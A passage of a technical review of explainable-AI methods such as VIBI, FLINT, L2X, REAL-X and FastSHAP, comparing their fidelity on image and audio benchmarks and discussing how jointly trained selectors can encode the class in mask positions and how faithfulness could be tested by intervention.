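| VIBI | 73.9 | 42.4 | 26.4 |
| GradCAM | 23.9 | 22.9 | 11.3 |
| FLINT | 10.9 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

VIBI has higher fidelity than FLINT on all three data sets, and FLINT does little better than random guessing among ten classes. FLINT's result comes from a single run. VIBI's scores on the first two data sets have standard deviations of 16 and 18 points over three runs, so their exact values are unreliable.

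The reversal makes sense given what each method produces. VIBI's explanation consists of real patches from the picture, which the classifier may still recognise. FLINT's consists of attributes and their relevance scores, and a picture that strongly activates one attribute need not look like any digit. An explanation that returned the whole input would score 100%, and PIQ's training target for these black-and-white pictures is the input itself. The measure therefore strongly favours PIQ over FLINT. This result is consistent with the earlier tables, but FLINT's lead there is only in agreement between the two networks' outputs.

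The VisCoIN paper compares the accuracy of the interpreters with that of the original classifier:

| Data set | Original classifier | VisCoIN | FLINT | Sarkar and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (young or old) | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| CUB-200 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 51.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.3 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Parekh and colleagues conclude that VisCoIN performs competitively with the original classifier, but similar accuracy does not establish high fidelity. VisCoIN and the classifier could agree on as few as 60% of the bird photographs if they never make a mistake on the same one, or as many as 99% if they make almost all the same mistakes.

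### Unequal conditions

In the FLINT paper, Parekh and colleagues call the comparison with VIBI and LIME unfair because FLINT uses the classifier's intermediate layers, while the other two are black-box explainers. They use the comparison only to show that FLINT's fidelity is high.

Some of their other choices favoured VIBI. They used the settings with the highest fidelity in VIBI's own paper, selecting 20 patches of 4×4 pixels. This covers 41% of an MNIST digit and 31% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, far more than most people would call brief. They also used approximator fidelity, the more lenient of VIBI's two scores. Rationale fidelity, the stricter score, was about four points lower in VIBI's own digit tests at this setting, which suggests that using it would widen FLINT's lead.

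Parekh and colleagues also gave VIBI generous settings for audio. They divided each spectrogram into 40 chunks, tried selecting between 5 and 20 of them, and reported whichever number gave the best fidelity. They trained VIBI for 100 epochs on ESC-50, compared with 35 for FLINT and L2I.

Tuning favoured FLINT on images. Its developers adjusted its loss weights for each data set, whereas some of VIBI's settings came from experiments that included no photographs or sketches, and the rest were the defaults in its published code. VIBI might have done better on CIFAR-10 with a larger approximator or smaller patches.

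FLINT's three developers also helped write the audio papers, so all the comparisons of output agreement between VIBI and FLINT above come from overlapping groups of researchers. They used VIBI's official code, and nothing suggests they ran it carelessly, but a test by VIBI's developers or a third party would be useful, especially given how much VIBI's results vary between experiments.

On ESC-50, FLINT and L2I had the further advantage of a pretrained target classifier. It had already been trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, and the researchers retrained only its prediction layers for ESC-50. The hidden layers that FLINT and L2I use therefore contain general knowledge about sound from a much larger data set. VIBI had to learn to imitate a 50-class classifier from 1,600 training clips, and the L2I paper mentions no pretraining for it. Pretraining VIBI's networks on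 AudioSet would give it similar knowledge without access to the target classifier's activations. If its fidelity then rose sharply, much of the 46-point gap would be due to pretraining rather than to knowledge of how the target classifier makes its decisions.

### Why the lead grows on harder data

VIBI's approximator has to learn the whole mapping from pixels to class. This is manageable for digits, which a small network can recognise well. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it has to imitate a ResNet18 that combines colours, textures and shapes over many layers. FLINT reuses most of those trained layers, so its own shallow network has much less to learn.

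VIBI's poor result on CIFAR-10 may be due more to a weak approximator than to badly chosen patches. With 20 patches in each of the twelve soft masks, the approximator may receive nearly the whole photograph, yet it matches the classifier only 64.2% of the time. Training the same approximator on complete pictures would test this. If its fidelity stayed near 64%, the low score would be weak evidence about the quality of VIBI's explanations.

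A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how hard it is to imitate. The classifiers for QuickDraw and CIFAR-10 have almost the same accuracy, yet FLINT's lead is twice as large on CIFAR-10. Sketches consist of lines on an empty background and have the same format as MNIST digits, which may make them easier for VIBI. The experiments also used a deeper target network for the sketches and photographs than for the digits and clothes, so they cannot separate the effect of harder pictures from that of a deeper classifier.

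Part of the trend comes from measuring the lead in percentage points. On MNIST, VIBI disagrees with the frozen classifier on only 4.2% of digits, so FLINT could not lead by more than 4.2 points. Comparing rates of disagreement gives a less regular pattern:

| Data set | VIBI disagrees (%) | FLINT disagrees (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 11.6 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
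| QuickDraw | 22.0 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.8 | 10.9 | 3.3 |

By this measure, FLINT's advantage on digits is almost as large as on photographs. But VIBI gets many more predictions wrong on harder data, and that increase matters more to a user than the ratio.

### Controls that would separate the causes

FLINT differs from VIBI in both its unit of explanation and its access to the classifier. Separating the effects of these two differences requires a system for each of the four combinations, but the FLINT and L2I papers cover only three. The table gives top-1 fidelity on ESC-50.

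| | Inputs and outputs only | Hidden-layer access |
|---|---|---|
| Selected chunks | VIBI: 27.7% | Not tested |
| Attributes or sound components | L2I reading the input: 34.5% | L2I: 65.7%; FLINT: 73.5% |

L2I's 34.5% comes from a single run on one part of the data set. Removing hidden-layer access lowered fidelity by 31 points there, and L2I without that access was only about 7 points ahead of VIBI. This is the best available evidence that access accounts for most of the gap, at least for sound. However, Parekh and colleagues point out that the network processing the input was also much simpler than the classifier. A fairer control would give that network as many layers as the classifier. A similar test of FLINT on CIFAR-10 would show whether the result also holds for images.

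The missing combination, a selector with access to hidden layers, needs careful design. The selector could read the classifier's activations and still pass only raw patches to the approximator. This would show whether the activations help to choose better patches, but the approximator's task would be as hard as before. Giving the approximator the activations at the selected positions would make its task easier, but an activation in a late layer can depend on most of a small picture. The approximator would then have information about patches that the explanation leaves out, so the selected patches would no longer explain its prediction.

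Access to hidden layers does not guarantee high fidelity. On QuickDraw, FLINT's fidelity with only the 9th convolutional layer was no higher than VIBI's on the frozen classifier, although the conditions differed. Fidelity depends on how much of the classifier's computation the interpreter can reuse.

The third control is a linear readout, a single layer trained to predict the classifier's output from its hidden activations. ResNet18 averages its last hidden layer over all positions, then applies a final linear layer. A readout of those averages could learn the same weights as the final layer and reach 100% fidelity without explaining anything. High fidelity alone is therefore weak evidence that an interpreter with access to hidden layers explains the classifier.

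A readout of the two earlier blocks that FLINT uses would be more informative than the comparison with VIBI. If the readout agreed with the frozen CIFAR-10 classifier on 97% of images, FLINT's 89.1% would mean that describing the picture with 36 attributes lowers fidelity by about 8 points. If the readout also reached only 89%, the attributes would not lower fidelity, and the remaining disagreement would come from the choice of layers. The comparison with VIBI cannot show which case holds, because VIBI doesn't use the hidden layers.

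## How an interpreter can match the classifier and still mislead

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into classes A and B, and every photograph has plain grey corners. A selector that can keep only one patch per photograph, trained together with its approximator, learns to keep the top-left corner for every A and the top-right corner for every B. The approximator receives a black picture with one grey square and outputs A if the square is on the left and B if it is on the right. It agrees with the classifier on every photograph, so fidelity is 100%, but the explanation is a plain grey patch that has nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

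This is the encoding problem, in which the selector signals the predicted class through its choice of parts rather than their content. The selector sees the whole photograph, so it can work out the class itself and pass the answer to the approximator. Joint training allows this because the approximator adapts to the selector's choices and the loss measures only the final prediction.

### Codes in trained selectors

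Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST digit, and its approximator still identified 96.0% of the digits. The pixel's position can identify a digit that reliably, whereas its brightness alone can't. Choosing one of 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits, and telling ten digits apart takes only 3.3. Choosing four of 49 patches, as in VIBI's tests, can carry up to 17.7 bits.

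Jethani and colleagues also prove that encoding can be the best solution to the training problem. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises every extra feature selected, then the best jointly trained selector keeps at most one feature per input. The first condition always holds when the target is the predicted class of a fixed classifier. If the target is a set of probabilities, each mask can serve as an index, and the approximator can learn which probabilities to output for each mask.

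L2X and VIBI have a fixed $k$ and no reward for selecting less, so the proof doesn't show that their training favours a code when real evidence would do as well. VIBI's compression term penalises masks that depend on the input, but probably too weakly to prevent encoding. A code for ten equally common digits requires at least 2.3 nats of dependence between mask and input. At $\beta = 0.1$, this adds about 0.23 nats to the loss for each draw included in the penalty, while knowing the digit can lower the prediction loss by up to 2.3 nats.

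A selector can also pass on real evidence but omit a feature that affects the decision. In one of the paper's synthetic data sets, the label depends on features 1 and 2 if feature 11 is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. A selector can pass on whichever group applies, and the approximator can infer from the group which rule to use. Feature 11 never needs to appear in the explanation, although it matters for every example. L2X selected it only 24% of the time. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example in which a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The explanation would show the scan or the X-ray but omit the blood test.

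### Training the approximator on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' check for encoding, EVAL-X, uses a separate network trained on randomly masked inputs. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\bigr]$$

where the mask $r$ keeps each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input, and $m(x,r)$ is the masked input. Since the masks are random, the position of the kept features reveals nothing about the class, and the network can only learn from their content. In the grey-corner example, it would see grey squares on both sides equally often for both classes and would output even odds.

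Their interpreter, REAL-X, uses the same idea in training. Its approximator learns only from randomly masked inputs, so it never adapts to the selector's choices. The selector then learns to choose features that help this approximator, with a penalty on the number selected.

The MNIST comparison included two other jointly trained methods. INVASE keeps or drops each feature separately and penalises the number kept. BASE-X is a control that follows REAL-X's procedure but trains the two networks jointly. All the methods learned from the true labels, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

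| Method | Own approximator | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X scores best with its own approximator but does little better than guessing under EVAL-X. The 30-point gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that joint training causes much of the problem, because the two methods otherwise use the same optimisation and penalty.

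However, the comparison puts L2X at a disadvantage. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that used the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network that saw the whole digit. This rule favours a selector that encodes, since a code needs very few features, and it led them to test L2X with one pixel. The result proves that approximator accuracy can't rule out encoding, but the test didn't measure how much L2X encodes with the four patches or ten words that people actually use.

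EVAL-X has a weakness with sparse explanations. Its training masks keep each of 784 pixels with probability 0.5, so they keep about 392 on average and practically never fewer than 300. The low scores for INVASE and BASE-X may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is feasible only when there are few features. REAL-X also has an advantage, because its selector was trained against a network with the same objective as EVAL-X.

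Another test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own approximator but 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists could not read a code in the positions of the selected regions, so their ranking supports the EVAL-X result. However, it measures usefulness for diagnosis, not faithfulness to a classifier.

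Among other common checks, rationale fidelity can't detect a code because it keeps the approximator that was trained alongside the selector. Training a fresh approximator on the selected chunks doesn't solve this, because it could learn the same code. Post-hoc accuracy is better at detecting a code because it uses the target classifier, which never learned the code. L2X's 84.8% on film reviews is therefore unlikely to come from encoding. Encoding might produce VIBI's 56.8%, but leakage through soft masks would also explain it. Using both post-hoc accuracy and EVAL-X would be sensible, since both can detect a code and they handle masked inputs differently.

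An interpreter without a selector can also encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network can do this in the weights when it outputs a new linear model for each input. SENN's accuracy on digits barely changed when its concepts were shuffled, which is consistent with this warning. AIM is less exposed because its weights have to predict how the classifier responds to many masked versions of a text.

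### How FastSHAP avoids the incentive

*FastSHAP* (2021) trains a network to output Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.5 with no features, 0.7 with the ears alone, 0.6 with the tail alone and 0.9 with both. The ears add 0.2 if revealed first and 0.3 if revealed second, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The tail's is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

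FastSHAP first trains a surrogate, a separate network that predicts the class from masked inputs. The explainer then learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the surrogate's probability given only the features in $S$, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the explainer's value for feature $i$. For the ears alone, the error is $0.7 - 0.5 - 0.25 = -0.05$.

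The explainer doesn't choose the sets $S$, which come from a fixed random distribution, and no other network uses its output to predict the class. It therefore can't use its values to pass the class to another network in code, and any value that didn't match the surrogate's behaviour would raise the loss. The values can still be inaccurate, and *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) points out that their accuracy depends on how flexible the explainer is and how much data it learns from.

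### What replaces the dropped features

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, describe selectors as statistical models in which the mask $z$ is a hidden variable:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The selector supplies the first factor and the approximator the second. In this framework, called LEX, the objectives of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all ways of maximising the likelihood of $y$. The methods differ in the selector, the approximator, the limit on the number of features, and the values that replace the features left out. The encoding problem arises because the likelihood depends only on how well the model predicts $y$, so a mask that acts as a code for $y$ can score as well as a mask that explains it.

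Senetaire and colleagues argue that how hidden features are filled in deserves more attention. A feature is properly hidden only if the prediction is averaged over the values it could plausibly have, given the visible features. They approximate this average by filling the gaps with random draws, ideally from a generative model of the data. In the grey-corner example, the approximator would receive a complete photograph, with a plausible A or B filled in around the grey corner. Whichever corner the selector kept, the completed picture would be equally likely to show either class, so the code would fail. Crude filling, though, could leave visible seams that reveal the mask.

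They tested this on pictures that place an MNIST digit beside an item of clothing, in random order. The label is the digit, so a selector that picks pixels from the clothing is making a mistake. When selectors kept about 10% of the pixels, filling the gaps with random draws led to fewer such mistakes than filling them with zeros, whether the zeros were used as in L2X or with REAL-X's separately trained approximator. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the choice of filling made little difference. The digit test can't detect a code that uses only blank pixels on the digit's side.

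Senetaire and colleagues replaced dropped features with constants from −10 to 9 on synthetic data with standard normal features. Selection got much worse when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1. Jethani and colleagues suggest marking dropped features with a value that never occurs in the data. Such a value marks a gap clearly, but these results suggest it makes the approximator's task harder.

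Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps to predict the label even after their values are known, which is a form of conditional dependence. In the grey-corner example, the classes are equally likely given the value of the top-left patch, but class A is certain once we know that the selector chose that patch. The definition doesn't involve joint training, so it can apply to explanations from any source. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations generated by a large language model encoded on one task.

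### Does the explanation describe the model or the data?

Preventing encoding ensures that the selected parts are informative about the class, but not that the classifier used them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, trained VIBI's two networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once on the classifier's outputs as usual and once on the true labels, so the second version had no contact with the classifier during training. The table gives results for 2×2 patches and $\beta = 0.1$. "Average drop" is the proportion of the predicted class's probability that is lost when the model receives only the selected patches, so lower is better.

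| Patches kept | Accuracy, classifier's outputs | Accuracy, true labels | Average drop, classifier's outputs | Average drop, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (6.25%) | 64.9% | 55.0% | 0.717 | 0.359 |
| 32 (12.5%) | 73.7% | 76.5% | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| 64 (25%) | 78.6% | 82.8% | 0.090 | 0.015 |

In Liu and colleagues' main table, the version trained on true labels had the lower average drop in six of the nine CIFAR-10 settings. They conclude that imitating the classifier is unnecessary and that the two versions select similar features.

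The evidence for similar features is indirect, because it consists of scores and example pictures rather than a count of the patches the two selectors had in common. The scores also vary erratically with $\beta$. At 32 patches, VIBI's accuracy was 73.7% at $\beta = 0.1$, 33.4% at 0.01 and 75.8% at 0.001. A better test would measure how many patches the two selectors share and compare that with the number shared by two ordinary VIBI runs that differ only in their random starting points.

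Even so, similar selections would not be surprising, because an accurate classifier's outputs are close to the true labels, and probably closer still on its training images. Liu and colleagues see this as a reason to stop imitating the classifier and focus on finding useful features. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how a particular classifier works. If an interpreter trained without the classifier scores equally well, the scores are not evidence that the explanation is about that classifier.

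L2X and VIBI cannot fully solve this problem with better training, because they learn only from whole inputs and the classifier's outputs for them. Suppose two classifiers give identical probabilities for every training photograph, but one detects water and the other detects hulls. Their selectors would have the same training data and, apart from random variation, would produce the same explanations, which could not be right for both classifiers. REAL-X has the same limitation, and so does FastSHAP if its surrogate learns only from outputs on whole inputs. LIME and AIM query the classifier with parts of the input missing, so they could distinguish the two classifiers, although a classifier might respond strangely to such inputs.

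There is a case for explanations that follow the data. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over a hidden feature's plausible values, given the visible ones, is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *FastSHAP* presents its surrogate as a way to measure the information a feature communicates rather than its role in the model's formula. In the boat example, where water and hulls always occur together, the surrogate can predict from either one that the classifier will output "boat". If the probability of "boat" is 0.5 when neither is visible and 1 when one or both are, each gets a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the classifier ignores hulls. These values correctly describe what predicts the classifier's output on such photographs, but they would mislead anyone who used them to guess what the classifier will do with a boat on a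 trailer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, whereas a causal effect concerns what would happen if somebody changed the feature. According to the survey, the assumptions needed to treat these associations as causal effects are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the classifier with the selected patches as extra training images. The retrained classifier was more robust, with 80.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images compared with 72.9% for the standard network. Retraining also raised agreement between the classifier's predictions for the selected patches and for the full image to 97–99%. But agreement is high because retraining changed the classifier to suit the explanations. If the selector used a code, the classifier could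 learn it during retraining, and post-hoc accuracy would then no longer detect it.

### Using FLINT's interpreter as the classifier

FLINT has no selector, but its classifier and interpreter process the shared hidden layers separately, so they can still output the same class based on different features. Suppose one hidden unit responds to wheels and another to road surfaces. The classifier's last block might output "car" because of the road, while the interpreter outputs "car" because of the wheels. Fidelity would be perfect on any test set where cars always stand on roads.

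Parekh and colleagues suggest letting the interpreter make the decisions when faithfulness is the priority. Doing so would rule out this mismatch and give a smaller network.

The largest drop in accuracy is on FashionMNIST, from 90.5% to 86.8%, which means about 39% more errors. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application. Users would know the size of the drop in advance, but they can't measure the harm from an unfaithful explanation in the same way.

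The proposal is good for people still choosing a classifier. It doesn't help an auditor explain a system already in use, because replacing the system doesn't reveal why it made its past decisions. The proposal also leaves the attributes as hard to interpret as before.

### One attribute per class

Attributes that merely repeat the class, which FLINT's developers tried to avoid, can give perfect fidelity. Let the classifier's scores for three classes be $s = (5, 2, 1)$. Define each attribute as its class's score minus the lowest score:

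$$\phi_j(x) = s_j(x) - \min_i s_i(x)$$

This gives attributes of $(4, 1, 0)$, none of them negative. If each attribute has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the interpreter's class scores are also $(4, 1, 0)$. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the interpreter's probabilities are identical to the classifier's, and fidelity is 100% on every input. Only one attribute contributes to the predicted class, so the explanation is as short as possible, but it only restates the prediction.

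FLINT's attributes could simply repeat the class scores. As with encoding, one network would then compute the prediction and another would only read it off. EVAL-X can't detect this, because it tests selected parts of the input and FLINT selects none. The reconstruction loss is only a partial safeguard, because the attributes could carry some detail about the picture as well as the class scores.

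A direct check would be to predict each attribute's activation from the classifier's output probabilities alone. If this worked almost perfectly, the attributes would carry almost no information beyond the output. If a wheel attribute varied widely among pictures with nearly the same probabilities, it would contain information that the probabilities don't, but this wouldn't show that the classifier uses wheels.

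### What an intervention on attributes would need

To find out whether the classifier uses what an attribute represents, a test has to change it inside the classifier. The classifier doesn't take $\phi_j$ as an input, so a researcher can't simply set it to zero there. One way round this, for an interpreter that reads a single hidden layer with activations $h$, is to find altered activations $h'$ such that

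$$\psi_j(h') = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \psi_i(h') = \psi_i(h) \text{ for all } i \neq j$$

where $\psi_j$ computes attribute $j$ from the layer. The classifier's remaining layers then run on $h'$. If the interpreter reads two layers, as FLINT does on photographs, the researcher has to alter the earlier one and recompute the later one, or the two will be inconsistent.

The interpreter should predict the result before the classifier runs. In the earlier car example, removing attribute 4 lowers the interpreter's probability of "car" from 0.73 to 0.38, so the interpreter predicts that the classifier will switch to "truck". Comparing predicted and actual changes over many pictures and attributes would give a score that depends on the classifier's own computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of neural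 networks should, among other things, be causal and falsifiable, and this test could prove an explanation wrong.

The alteration also has to be realistic. An unrestricted search might find a tiny change to $h$ that switches off the attribute without removing the wheels from the rest of the representation. Using activations from real pictures in which the attribute is inactive would reduce this risk. Another option, similar to L2I's removal of sound components, is to edit the photograph, provided that the edit removes the wheels and little else. In either case, comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

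A second set of changes should alter the hidden layer's activations but leave every attribute the same. FLINT summarises thousands of activations in 36 attributes on CIFAR-10, so there are many ways to do this. If realistic changes of this kind often alter the classifier's prediction, the classifier relies on something the attributes leave out.
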